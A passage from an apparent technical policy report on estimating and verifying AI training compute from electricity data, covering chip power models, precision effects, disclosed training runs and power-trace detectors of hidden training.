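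For large models, predicted power is almost constant as the number of operations per step increases. The equation gives 7.16 kW for 10^17 operations per step and 7.23 kW for 10^18, an increase of 1% for ten times as many operations. If a verifier measured 7.16 kW and allowed for an error of 5.4%, the number of operations per step could be anywhere between about 10^13 and 10^24.

The predicted power depends little on x, as one entry in the study's table of workloads illustrates. The table lists slightly more operations per step for the 13-billion-parameter Llama run than for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 run, although it gives a batch size of 8 for Llama and 2,048 for GPT-3. The Llama figure is almost certainly far too high, because it would require texts thousands of times longer than GPT-3's. But reducing it a thousandfold would change the predicted power by only 3%.

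Even with a steeper curve, the verifier could not work out total compute, because x counts operations per step, not per second. A developer who doubles the batch size may double both the operations in a step and the time it takes, leaving the rate and the power unchanged. The experiment by Fernandez and colleagues, in which throughput per H100 fell by 37% while power fell by 6%, is a better test of estimating computation from power. There, a 1% error in power would correspond to an error of about 6% in the rate of computation.

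Part of the reason is that every chip has a power limit. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a controller on the chip lowers its voltage and clock frequency to stay within rated power. Once a chip reaches the limit, better software can make it compute faster but can't increase its power draw. At Brookhaven, the stress test of pure matrix multiplication drew less than 1% more power than the Llama run, which also had to move data and wait for it.

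A meter on a busy H100 site can therefore be used to estimate server-hours much more accurately than the rate of computation. Suppose a developer trains on 1,250 servers for 29 days at an MFU of 40%, reaching 10^25 FLOP. If it declared half the server-hours, a reading of 6.7 GWh would show that the declaration was false, because the declared servers could not have used that much energy even at rated power. If it declared the server-hours correctly but claimed an MFU of 25%, its declared compute would be 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Based on the experiment on 2,048 H100s, the expected energy would be only about 6% lower, a difference within the power model's error.

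A verifier's chance of catching a false claim of inefficiency depends on the cause the developer gives. On a single A100, the slope Enskat and Wiesner measured implies that the same drop in MFU would reduce power by about 18%, which a verifier who knew the settings could detect. Chips keep drawing power while they wait for the network, so a developer trying to explain away a missing third of its compute would do best to blame network delays.

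### What the electricity pays for inside a chip

Karfakis and colleagues explain the weak link between power and arithmetic by assigning an amount of energy to each kind of work. The figures below are for an A100, in picojoules (trillionths of a joule), and exclude static power.

| Work | Energy (picojoules) | Amount for one joule |
|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in the matrix units | 0.70 | 1.4 trillion operations |
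| One 16-bit operation outside them | 12.97 | 77 billion operations |
| Fetching one byte from the shared on-chip cache | 37.68 | 27 gigabytes |
| Sending one byte to another chip | 64 | 16 gigabytes |
| Fetching one byte from main memory | 104.88 | 9.5 gigabytes |

An A100 running at its peak of 312 trillion matrix operations per second would use 218 watts for the arithmetic. Reading from main memory at full speed, about 2 terabytes per second, would use 214 watts. A chip that mostly moves data can therefore draw about as much power as one that mostly calculates, which explains the high power at a batch size of 1. At an MFU of 28%, matrix arithmetic would account for only about 61 of the 307 watts that Enskat and Wiesner measured.

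These energy figures also fit the measured slope reasonably well. Each additional point of MFU should add 2.2 watts for arithmetic, about half of the 4.49 watts that Enskat and Wiesner found. Most of the other half probably comes from data movement, since a chip that calculates faster also has to move data faster.

Karfakis and colleagues added up these energy values and the static power to predict the energy of 43 training runs on one A100, with an average error of 4.4%. They did not fit the values to the training runs, so a verifier could in principle use the method on a new type of chip after a few laboratory tests. For the H100, however, they checked only the predicted counts of operations and bytes, not the predicted energy.

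The verifier cannot calculate the number of operations from the energy alone. One joule could have powered 1.4 trillion matrix operations, moved 9.5 gigabytes from memory, or done many mixtures of the two. The verifier would also need to know how many bytes the run moved per operation, which depends on the model, the batch size, the precision and the parallel layout.

### Precision and software

*Environmental Impact of Hardware Usage and Replacement Practices in Local AI Training* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching between 32-bit and 16-bit training had a very large effect on the number of images processed per joule. The researchers trained a vision transformer, an image model built like a language model, on one RTX A6000, with a wattmeter on the entire server. The network and image size stayed the same, so the usual count of operations per image did too.

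Mixed precision, which does most of the arithmetic in 16 bits and keeps sensitive steps in 32, raised images per joule by 188%. Adding compiled code and a faster method for comparing the parts of an image brought the total gain to about fourfold. Developers of large language models already use such methods, so few of them could quadruple their compute this way. But a verifier who calibrated the conversion from energy to compute with unoptimised code would underestimate the developers' compute by a factor of about four.

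Software updates alone can change operations per joule. Versions of PyTorch, the most common training software, before 1.12 were about 85% more efficient in the same test because they rounded 32-bit numbers by default to multiply them faster. Version 1.12 turned the rounding off. The first version with the new compiler and attention method then made mixed-precision training 25% less efficient, and the next version made it 43% more efficient than it was before either release. Storage can matter as much. Training from a mechanical hard disk processed 65% fewer images per joule until López-Rauhut and colleagues changed the data format.

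There is less evidence on 8-bit arithmetic, which could in theory double operations per joule. *A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) reports that 8-bit training took 7–22% less time than 16-bit training, but does not measure energy. If power stayed the same, operations per joule would rise by 8–28%.

Tests on finished models give a similar range. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compares 28 pairs of 8-bit and 16-bit set-ups on the same hardware. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy overall. On eight H100s they used 21% less, which is equivalent to 27% more work per joule. However, *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) found that 8-bit used up to 56% more energy at batch sizes of 8 to 16, because the chips had too little work to benefit from the faster arithmetic.

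An operator that secretly trained in 8-bit would therefore probably get about a quarter more compute from its electricity, not twice as much. That would still make a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP look like one just below the EU threshold. A large developer with specialised software might exceed the gain in these tests.

### Power caps

Operators can cap a chip's power. The chip then lowers its clock frequency, which lets it run at a lower voltage, and the energy of each operation falls with the square of the voltage. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts, 100 of them static. If it slows by 20% and its voltage drops by 10%, its power falls to 489 watts. It does 80% of the work with 70% of the power, so operations per joule rise by 15%. With a much lower cap, the chip takes so long that the extra static energy outweighs the saving.

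The measured benefit of power caps varies greatly between chips. The best cap raised efficiency by 4–5% on the two newest cards that López-Rauhut and colleagues tested, but they cite an earlier study that found gains of up to 45% on an H100 training a vision transformer. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports that lower caps generally improved efficiency on the H100 and H200 in a test of 64-bit matrix multiplication. At 200 watts, though, the H200's memory used so much of the available power that the arithmetic units had to slow sharply, and efficiency fell.

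With a gain of 45%, a run of 10^25 FLOP would look like one of 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Developers usually want expensive chips to run as fast as possible, so they are less tempted to cap them. But a site with more chips than its grid connection can supply may cap them anyway, and Jain and colleagues note that operators of large clusters have started to cap clock frequency for this reason.

Power caps also make a low power reading ambiguous. If a server draws 6 kW instead of 7.7 kW, its chips may be waiting for data, which lowers operations per joule, or running under a cap, which raises it. To tell which, the verifier would have to check the cap and clock frequency in the chips' management software, or run a test job on the server.

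### Blackwell chips

In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) measured two chips from the Nvidia generation after the H100. The B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and the newer B300 at 1,100 watts. The table gives their results for 16-bit training of two image models on eight chips, and the last column divides the throughput per chip by its power.

| Model | Chip | Images per second, eight chips | Watts per chip | Images per joule |
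|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | B200 | 9,100 | 930 | 1.2 |
| ViT-Large | B300 | 10,600 | 1,012 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-50 | B200 | 20,300 | 580 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50 | B300 | 6,800 | 506 | 1.7 |

Training ViT-Large, a vision transformer, kept both chips above 90% of their rated power. The H100 servers never averaged more than 76% of their rated power, although that rating covers the entire server, not just the chips. A verifier who assumed every AI chip draws about three-quarters of its rating could therefore be wrong about newer hardware.

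On ResNet-50, the B300 drew 13% less power than the B200 but processed only a third as many images per second, so the B200 processed 2.6 times as many images per joule. Zand and colleagues suspect either delays in starting many small calculations or software that Nvidia has not yet tuned for the B300. If the software is the cause, an update could more than double operations per joule on the same hardware. A conversion factor measured before the update would then underestimate the compute by more than half.

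The results for language-model training could differ. The B300 did well on ViT-Large but trained another transformer, a weather model, at only an eighth of the B200's speed, so the type of model does not reliably predict how well the B300 will perform. The figures for the two image models also come from one short run each, with power readings from one of the eight chips. Zand and colleagues put the usual variation between runs at 2–4%, far too little to explain the gap on ResNet-50.

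### Differences between identical chips

Chips of the same model differ slightly in manufacture, and some sit in hotter parts of the building. *PRISM* (2025) reports tests on production clusters with tens of thousands of Nvidia chips each. The time to complete the same matrix multiplication varied between chips by 1.6% to 14%. Among A100s, clock frequencies differed by as much as 500 megahertz, which corresponded to a 140-watt difference in power draw.

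These differences matter most when a verifier measures operations per joule on a small sample and applies the result to a whole site. An operator that chose the sample could offer its least efficient server, which would make the site's compute look smaller. If the verifier picked a few dozen servers at random, most of the variation would average out.

In a large run, slow chips also hold back the others, because all of them have to finish a step before the next one starts. Go describes a power failure in one server that slowed its chips more than fourfold and disrupted the whole training job. While they waited, the healthy chips would have kept drawing at least their static power without performing any operations for the job.

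### From one server to a large cluster

Measurements on a single server can understate the energy needed to train on many. In the MLPerf results, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the same quality took 3.4 kWh on one server and 5.4 kWh on eight, with the same total batch size. If both runs took about the same number of steps, operations per joule fell by more than a third. With 64 servers and a larger batch, the energy rose to 12.1 kWh. These runs lasted between two minutes and half an hour, so startup took a larger share of the time than it would in a run of several weeks.

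Single-server measurements also omit the network switches, storage and other equipment that servers share. Newkirk and colleagues added an estimate for the network to the energy of their multi-server runs. Karfakis and colleagues left out the separate switches that connect the chips, even in their eight-chip tests. A whole-building meter includes the electricity all this equipment uses, so a verifier who converts its reading to compute using a single-server figure will tend to overestimate the compute.

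Power per server seems to change less than efficiency as systems grow. The GPT-3 run on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kW per server, within 2% of the figure for the single Brookhaven server. But that run used only 512 chips for less than an hour, whereas a run of 10^25 FLOP might use 10,000 H100s for a month. Over that time some servers fail, others stand by as spares, and the developer may have to repeat work after a crash. A test of a few hours on healthy hardware cannot measure how these affect electricity use.

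## Energy and compute reported for real training runs

A few developers have published enough about full training runs to test the conversion from electricity to compute. In four runs where researchers logged the chips' power, H100s performed between 3.6 × 10^11 and 4.8 × 10^11 operations per joule. Most other published energy figures are calculated from the developer's own records of computing time, so they cannot confirm the conversion. The final run may use less than a fifth of the electricity used to develop a model.

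### Nine disclosed runs

The best records come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that releases the data and code behind its OLMo models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the energy used in two runs of pre-training, the main stage in which a language model learns from text. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) covers the next generation, Olmo 3. For both papers, the researchers logged GPU power during training.

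The figures for Meta's Llama models come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* and *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025). Only two developers in the table published both compute and energy. A group of Swiss public institutions did so in *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on their open model with 70 billion parameters, and NVIDIA (2025) did so on the model card for its Nemotron Nano 2 models. For the other developers' models, the compute in the table is 6 × parameters × tokens, using the models' nominal sizes, so it could be off by several per cent.

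| Model | Chip | Training compute (FLOP) | Energy (MWh) | Basis of the energy figure | FLOP per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | H100 | 1.7 × 10^23 | 131 | Logged GPU power | 3.6 × 10^11 |
| OLMo 2 13B | H100 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 257 | Logged GPU power | 4.7 × 10^11 |
| Olmo 3 7B | H100 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 146 | Logged GPU power | 4.8 × 10^11 |
| Olmo 3 32B | H100 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 681 | Logged GPU power | 4.7 × 10^11 |
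| Llama 3.1 8B | H100 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1,022 | Rated power | 2.0 × 10^11 |
| Apertus 70B | GH200 | 6.7 × 10^24 | 5,000 | Assumed 560 W per module | 3.7 × 10^11 |
| Llama 2 7B | A100 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 74 | Rated power | 3.2 × 10^11 |
| Llama 2 13B | A100 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 147 | Rated power | 2.9 × 10^11 |
| Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | Nvidia, 8-bit training | 1.5 × 10^24 | 708 | Company's estimate | 5.7 × 10^11 |

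The OLMo and Llama rows cover only the GPUs. The Apertus row also includes the CPU, which shares a module with the GPU. None of these figures is a utility's meter reading.

Three of the four runs with logged power agree to within about 3% on operations per joule, which is closer than the rounded model sizes justify. The exception is OLMo 2 7B. Ai2 trained it on the same cluster as Olmo 3 7B, which is about the same size, but Olmo 3 7B got 35% more operations per joule, presumably through better software. A verifier who had calibrated the conversion from energy to compute on OLMo 2 7B would have underestimated Olmo 3 7B's compute by 26%.

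Across all the H100-generation rows, including Apertus, the highest figure is 2.4 times the lowest. The four logged H100 runs average about 1.4 times as many operations per joule as Llama 2 7B on A100s. That matches the gain estimated from Fernandez and colleagues' measurements, but partly by luck, because using rated power makes the Llama figure too low.

Model size also affects the number of operations per joule. The 2025 paper by Morrison and colleagues includes five small experimental models, each trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. The one with 20 million parameters got about 0.9 × 10^11 operations per joule of GPU energy, less than a fifth of the figure for OLMo 2 13B, and the one with 700 million got about 3 × 10^11. Models this small are far below a legal threshold, but a verifier should not use them for calibration. A mixture-of-experts model with one billion active parameters used only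 8% more energy per trillion tokens than an ordinary one-billion-parameter model, much less than the 50% penalty Wang and colleagues add in their carbon estimates.

Olmo 3 32B also provides a check on the worked example, which assumed 4.1 × 10^11 operations per joule of IT energy. Morrison and colleagues estimate that the run used 1,423 MWh of site energy, of which 1,186 MWh is IT energy at their PUE of 1.2. At the worked example's rate, that IT energy corresponds to 1.75 × 10^24 FLOP, 52% more than the actual figure. Most of the error comes from MFU, which was about 31% rather than the assumed 40%. The rest comes from the energy estimate, in which the researchers multiplied the logged GPU energy by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server and other IT equipment. That implies about 9 kW for every eight chips, but H100 servers drew about 7.7 kW in other measurements. Network switches and storage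 might account for some of the difference.

### Energy figures calculated from computing time

A common way to estimate energy is to multiply GPU-hours (the number of chips times the hours they ran) by the chip's rated power. Meta used this method for its Llama models. Newkirk and colleagues explain that power readings are rarely available months or years after training. The method usually overestimates the energy, but it has a more serious problem for testing whether electricity tracks compute. The test would be circular, because the energy estimate is itself calculated from GPU-hours, a measure of compute.

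Some developers calculate their compute from GPU-hours as well. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, multiplies the average speed of the chips by about 250,000 GPU-hours, mostly on A100s, to get 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. It uses this total to show that the model is well below the EU threshold of 10^25. Suppose someone then estimated the energy from the same hours and the A100's rated power of 400 watts:

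operations per joule = (GPU-hours × average FLOP/s) ÷ (GPU-hours × rated power)

= 63 trillion FLOP/s ÷ 400 W = 1.6 × 10^11

Compute and energy were both calculated from the logged GPU-hours, without measuring any electricity, so the hours cancel out of their ratio. If the developer had left half of its hours out of the log, both figures would be half as large and the ratio would look just as plausible.

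The Llama figures are only partly circular, because only the energy is calculated from GPU-hours, while the compute is calculated from parameters and tokens. The ratio of compute to energy therefore depends partly on how fast the chips worked, but not on how much power they actually drew. For Llama 3.1 8B, 1,022 MWh at 700 watts per chip is 1.46 million GPU-hours, which implies an MFU of 14%. The same calculation gives 40% for Llama 2 7B. Meta's engineers are unlikely to have become that much less efficient, so the newer model's hours probably include work beyond a single pass over its 15 trillion training tokens.

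*Apertus* reports around 6 million GPU-hours for its main run, which would be 3.4 GWh at the assumed 560 watts. Its published figure of 5 GWh instead fits a separate estimate that the run would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. Dividing the same compute by these two energies gives 5.6 × 10^11 or 3.7 × 10^11 operations per joule, so the choice of hours changes the result by nearly 50%.

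Nvidia's model card lists 1.45 × 10^24 FLOP and 708.3 MWh for pre-training the 12B model, and 1.53 × 10^24 FLOP and 747.6 MWh for everything on the card. Both pairs work out to the same number of operations per joule, within rounding. Real training stages differ far more than that, so Nvidia probably applied one fixed rate to all of them. The high number of operations per joule is believable because Nvidia pre-trained the model in 8-bit precision, but it isn't independent evidence of how much energy 8-bit training uses.

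According to *Olmo 3* (2025), Ai2's technical report, DeepSeek reported that its V3 model cost $5.576 million, a figure converted from hours on H800 chips. An outsider could convert the dollars back into hours and then into kilowatt-hours, but only by assuming how much power the chips drew.

Logged figures avoid the circularity but still depend on the developer's bookkeeping. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports 257 MWh of GPU energy for OLMo 2 13B. The 2025 paper by Morrison and colleagues lists 230 MWh for the same model, in a table whose other figures include the site's overhead. The 230 figure equals 257 divided by the PUE of 1.12, but 257 should have been multiplied by the PUE, which gives 288 MWh. Both papers report 101 tonnes of carbon dioxide, which corresponds to 288 MWh. The researchers also took power data from one server in each run and scaled it up to the whole cluster.

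### Differences between stages of one model

Morrison, Smith and Strubell break down Olmo 3's energy by stage, so readers can see how the conversion changes within a single project. After pre-training, Ai2 trained the 32B model on selected data ("mid-training"), long texts and worked examples. In the reinforcement learning stage, one group of chips ran the model to generate answers to problems, and another updated its parameters according to which answers were correct.

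| Stage (32B reasoning model) | Tokens | Watts per GPU | Site energy (MWh) | FLOP per joule of GPU energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 trillion | 649 | 1,423 | 4.7 × 10^11 |
| Mid-training, first run | 100 billion | 668 | 20.3 | 5.5 × 10^11 |
| Long texts | 50 billion | 541 | 26.6 | 2.1 × 10^11 |
| Reinforcement learning, adjusting parameters | 18.7 billion | 212 | 12.1 | 1.7 × 10^11 |
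| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | About 18.7 billion (assumed) | 600 | 85.8 | 0.08 × 10^11 |

The figure for long texts is too low because the simple formula omits some of the work, but the drop in reinforcement learning is real. The chips that adjusted the parameters were idle about 75% of the time, waiting for answers. The chips that generated the answers drew nearly as much power as in pre-training but did very little arithmetic per joule, because a model produces text one token at a time and has to fetch its parameters from memory again for each step.

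The last row is calculated as if the model wrote about as many tokens as the trainer processed, with two operations per parameter for each written token. On that basis, reinforcement learning as a whole used about 17 times as much electricity per operation as pre-training. Even if the model had written five times as many tokens and Ai2 had discarded most of them, the factor would still be about eight.

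Reinforcement learning's lower compute per unit of energy hardly affects the total for Olmo 3 32B, because that stage used only 7% as much energy as pre-training. But if a developer split its energy equally between the two stages, a verifier who applied the pre-training rate to all of it would estimate almost twice the true compute. A developer could therefore plausibly explain away a high meter reading by claiming that much of the energy went to reinforcement learning.

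The same records include two runs in which Ai2 trained the 32B model on the worked examples, with learning rates of 0.00005 and 0.00008, before merging the results. Each run processed about 22.1 billion tokens. They used 12,417 and 12,447 kWh of site energy, a difference of 0.2%. This supports the finding from smaller models that the learning rate barely affects energy use when the amount of training is fixed.

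### Electricity outside the final run

Before a final run, developers train many smaller or shorter versions to choose the data and hyperparameters, and some of those attempts fail. Three projects have published energy figures for at least part of this work. The earliest is the 2022 Arabic language model Noor, described in *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026).

| Project | Final runs (MWh) | Other counted work (MWh) | Share outside final runs |
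|---|---|---|---|
| Noor, four models up to 13B | 41.6 | 10.7 | 20% |
| OLMo and OLMo 2, models up to 13B | 913 | 459 | 33% |
| Olmo 3, 7B and 32B | 1,947 | About 8,300 | 81% |
| Olmo 3, including synthetic data | 1,947 | About 10,300 | 84% |

The Noor figure covers only early research and is based on rated power. Ai2's 459 MWh covers 813 development runs. The 2026 paper describes development as about 50% of total compute, but development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total, according to the original energy figures.

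The jump to over 80% for Olmo 3 has two main causes. Ai2 added several stages after pre-training, each with its own settings to tune, and development took more than 90% of the GPU-hours in each of those stages. Development also took a large share of the pre-training GPU-hours, at 68.5%. Separately, Ai2 used about 2,000 MWh on a government supercomputer to generate synthetic training data, slightly more than all the final runs used together.

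A meter would have recorded the development work along with the final runs. The Olmo 3 training cluster used about 10.2 GWh of site energy in total. At the efficiency of the 32B pre-training run, that converts to 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost seven times the compute of the largest model and not far below the EU threshold. The total is still a rough upper limit on any single model's compute, but it is a poor estimate of it.

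Other developers did similar extra work. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the successor to Apertus, describes an auxiliary model the developers trained to help filter their text data. They also ran two versions of the reinforcement learning stage in parallel, and only the better one led to the released models. Morrison and colleagues cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up only 10–23% of research computing spending at three major AI companies. The final runs' share of energy may differ from their share of spending, and their share of operations could be higher than either because development work often uses chips less efficiently.

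### Failures, restarts and idle time

Even the final run uses electricity for work that does not end up in the model. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe how this happened with Apertus 70B, which they trained on a Swiss supercomputer shared with other scientists. Other users' jobs slowed the storage system and left chips waiting for data. The GPU driver triggered an operating system fault that crashed servers during long jobs. A bug in another piece of Nvidia software made almost every large job fail at startup until the engineers replaced that software. They saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, so a crash could force them to repeat up to 250 steps.

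Once the system was stable, each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second. At that speed, training on 15 trillion tokens takes 5.8 million GPU-hours, close to the 6 million that *Apertus* reports for the main run. The 90-day estimate, which allows for overheads, is 8.8 million GPU-hours, so about a third of the reserved GPU time would go to something other than training at full speed.

Coles and colleagues switched on a setting that shifts some of each module's power budget from memory to arithmetic. Training became faster within the same power limit, so the run performed more operations per joule, but an outside meter would have shown little or no difference in power.

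Losses vary between projects. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% when the slow warm-up after each restart is included. The final reinforcement learning runs for the first version of Olmo 3's 32B reasoning model took about five days, including at least one day lost to instability. Ai2 had 1,024 H100s available for about 56 days, or 1.38 million GPU-hours. The stages up to and including the worked examples used 1.12 million of those hours, and the rest went to later stages, evaluation and lost time.

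*Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports a broader claim by Nvidia that as little as 60% of a data centre's power goes to AI work, with failures and restarts taking 10%. The 60% figure is not a reliable average, because "as little as" describes a bad case and Nvidia sells products meant to reduce this waste. If the figure did apply to a site, a verifier who converted all the site's electricity to compute at an ideal rate would overestimate the useful compute by two-thirds. Whether operations lost in a crash should count at all depends on the legal definition of training compute.

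### How frontier runs might differ

Olmo 3 32B, the largest run in the table with logged power, used about 12% of the compute that triggers the EU presumption and about 1% of the American threshold. Apertus 70B reached two-thirds of the EU figure, but its developers assumed its power draw rather than logging it. All four logged runs come from one organisation, which publishes its methods on principle. Their results agree partly because the runs shared software, hardware and staff.

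A commercial developer might get more computation per joule, especially with newer number formats. NVIDIA (2026) pre-trained Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 55 billion active parameters, on about 20 trillion tokens, mainly in 4-bit precision. This took roughly 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. At Olmo 3 32B's computation per joule, the GPUs would have needed 3.9 GWh, but 4-bit arithmetic may have reduced that considerably.

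Newer hardware doesn't guarantee a large gain in operations per joule, however. At an MFU of 21%, each B300 in the Beam run performed about 470 trillion operations per second. If it drew 1,100 watts, Nvidia's rating for the standard B300, it performed 4.3 × 10^11 operations per joule, slightly fewer than Ai2's H100s. The true figure is probably higher, because the developers used a "Max-Q" version of the chip that may draw less power. Heavier use of reinforcement learning would also lower a frontier developer's average.

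The four logged runs suggest that 10^25 FLOP of 16-bit pre-training on H100s would take roughly 6 to 8 GWh of GPU energy. Applying that range to a frontier run on other chips, in other formats, would be guesswork unless the developer of at least one such run had published both its logged energy and its operation count.

The finding about development work probably generalizes better, because Ai2's energy records and the financial estimates for three much larger companies both support it. In the worked example, 81 GWh at the main meter corresponded to one run of 10^26 FLOP. If the 81 GWh instead covered all of a frontier developer's research and training, and the final run's share of energy matched its 10–23% share of spending, the final model would have taken only about 1 × 10^25 to 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

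## Using power traces and grid data to find training

A monthly electricity total does not show whether the electricity went to training or to answering users' queries. A verifier can often tell the two apart with a power trace, which records how power draw changes from moment to moment, because training makes thousands of chips speed up and slow down together. The trace is much less useful for working out how many operations the training took. Traces also cover only metered sites, so a verifier needs other ways to find undeclared chips.

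### The rhythm of a training run

In each training step, chips draw more power while calculating than while exchanging their results. Because the chips wait for one another, the whole site's power draw rises and falls once per step.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect this rhythm. They had no recordings from a large site, so they simulated one. In their model, a training step takes between 0.7 and 2 seconds, calculation takes up 55–80% of that time, and power drops by about 30% during the exchange. They took these figures from an earlier model of AI loads on the grid, which draws on published measurements of chips and data centres.

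Answering queries also makes power fluctuate, but irregularly, because requests arrive at random and the server keeps changing the group of requests it is working on. The difference is visible in the power trace's spectrum, which shows how much of the variation occurs at each frequency. Training at one step per second produces a narrow peak at 1 hertz (Hz, or cycles per second), while answering queries produces variation across a broad range of frequencies.

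The frequency of the training peak shifts because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for seconds to hours. In the simulations, a test for one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the frequency was stable, but only 59% when it typically varied by 0.1 Hz and 23% when it typically varied by 0.4 Hz.

### Following a moving peak

Kimpson and colleagues therefore used a method from sonar that tracks a signal as its frequency changes. The detector cuts a five-minute trace into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds each. For each piece, it calculates the spectrum at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. It then picks one frequency per piece, so that the picks form a path through the trace, and searches for the path with the highest score:

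score = (total contrast along the path − total frequency steps moved) ÷ number of pieces

Contrast is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the power at the chosen frequency to the median power in that piece. One frequency step is 0.0625 Hz. A training peak scores well because it stays strong and moves slowly. In query traffic, the strongest frequency jumps around, so a path either loses points for following it or has low contrast from staying at one frequency.

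The detector reports training when the score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at about 0.91 so that 1% of traces without a large training run would exceed it. To exceed it, the power along the path has to average roughly 2.5 times the median after the deduction for movement. One example trace of query traffic scored 0.73.

The test used 200 traces with a large training run and 200 with query traffic instead. Both sets also included several small training and fine-tuning runs, which accounted for a tenth of the peak power. The detector found every large run when the frequency varied by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of them when it varied by 1.5 Hz.

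A false-alarm rate of 1% would be too high for continuous monitoring. With 288 five-minute windows in a day, a site that did no large-scale training would set off about three alarms daily. Kimpson and colleagues reduce false alarms by combining the windows. For each window, they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 comparison windows without large-scale training that scored at least as high. They multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by 1 ÷ (2√p) for each window and raise an alarm when the total passes 1,000.

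An ordinary window with a p-value of 0.5 multiplies the total by about 0.7. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 comparisons multiplies it by 35, so two such windows at the start would raise an alarm. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this rule produced three false alarms.

### A faster meter than the utility's

The detector needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, it found only 33% of the training runs. When each reading was averaged over a full second, it found only 32%, because each reading then covered about one whole training step and the high and low power averaged out. A meter that filters out fast variations before taking its readings would need about 3.4 readings a second.

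One 15-minute reading from a billing meter would cover about 900 one-second training steps. Parshall found no American utility that streams sub-second data from commercial meters, except in pilot projects. A verifier would probably have to install its own meter where the power enters the site.

Real training steps may also take longer than the simulations assume. Parshall analysed chip power logs from three real H100 jobs, in which steps took 10 to 16 seconds. The detector searches for steps of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it might miss such jobs unless the verifier widened the search, which Kimpson and colleagues note is possible with longer pieces of trace. Longer steps also require less frequent meter readings, since one every five seconds is just enough to register a ten-second cycle.

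The logs support the basic idea. In one job, the power draw of 16 chips rose and fell almost exactly together, and their combined power changed by about a fifth in each step. But all three jobs were small, and none pre-trained a language model. Nobody has yet tested the detector on a large real run using a meter outside the building.

Other workloads can have a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads, including an ordinary program with a repeating cycle, queries that arrived in regular waves, and a chip's power controller. Classifiers that combined the tracking score with other features labelled all five as training in at least 97% of traces. An alarm is therefore a reason to inspect a site, but weak evidence of a violation on its own. It would be even weaker where the operator may lawfully train smaller models, because the detector cannot identify which run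 is producing the rhythm or measure that run's size.

### Tests on real chips

Measurements closer to the chip contain more detail. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200, the successor to the H100, and made 930 five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. The recordings covered 17 language models, each in training and in use, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling.

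Their classifier detects whether the chip is doing AI work and, if so, distinguishes training from answering queries. It was right 97% of the time on previously unseen models. The most distinctive part of training was the parameter update, when power briefly dips because the chip does little arithmetic but moves a lot of data to and from memory. Keeping only one reading in 256 barely changed the results, so the probe did not need its full speed.

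The power signal from a single chip differs from the rhythm of a whole site. A chip running alone doesn't exchange results with others, and Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power of one busy A100 by only a few watts out of about 370. The single-chip results therefore cannot confirm that the facility detector would work. They support a separate method that would need a probe on each chip or small group of chips, and the site in the worked example has 10,000 chips.

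In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used sensors already on the chips to record power, temperature, memory use and six other signals once a second. The recordings covered nine types of Nvidia chip and servers with up to eight chips. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips all answering queries would produce about 300 false detections at any one time.

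Once-a-second readings are enough here because the classifier uses several signals and does not have to follow the rhythm of each step. When the researchers fitted it to one type of data-centre chip and tested it on another, its accuracy stayed above 90%. The main weakness is that the operator controls the software that sends the readings to the verifier. Rahman and Tajdari say that an outside regulator would need chips with built-in protection against false readings.

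These two classifiers learn what training looks like. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead fitted a model only to the work an operator had declared and flagged anything that looked different. The declared work was an H200 processing prompts, generating text and idling. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, although it had been given no examples of training. It also caught all 188 training episodes hidden among ordinary queries, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

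The method depends on a good recording of the declared work. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recording, the monitor signaled an alarm almost the entire time the chip was idle. A verifier would quickly notice that mistake. A corrupted recording is more dangerous because the monitor can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally.

| Study | What the researchers measured | Readings per second | Result without disguise | False alarms |
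|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | 20 (2 would do) | Found 96–100% of large runs | 1% of five-minute windows |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one H200 | 10 million | 97% accuracy | Included in the accuracy figure |
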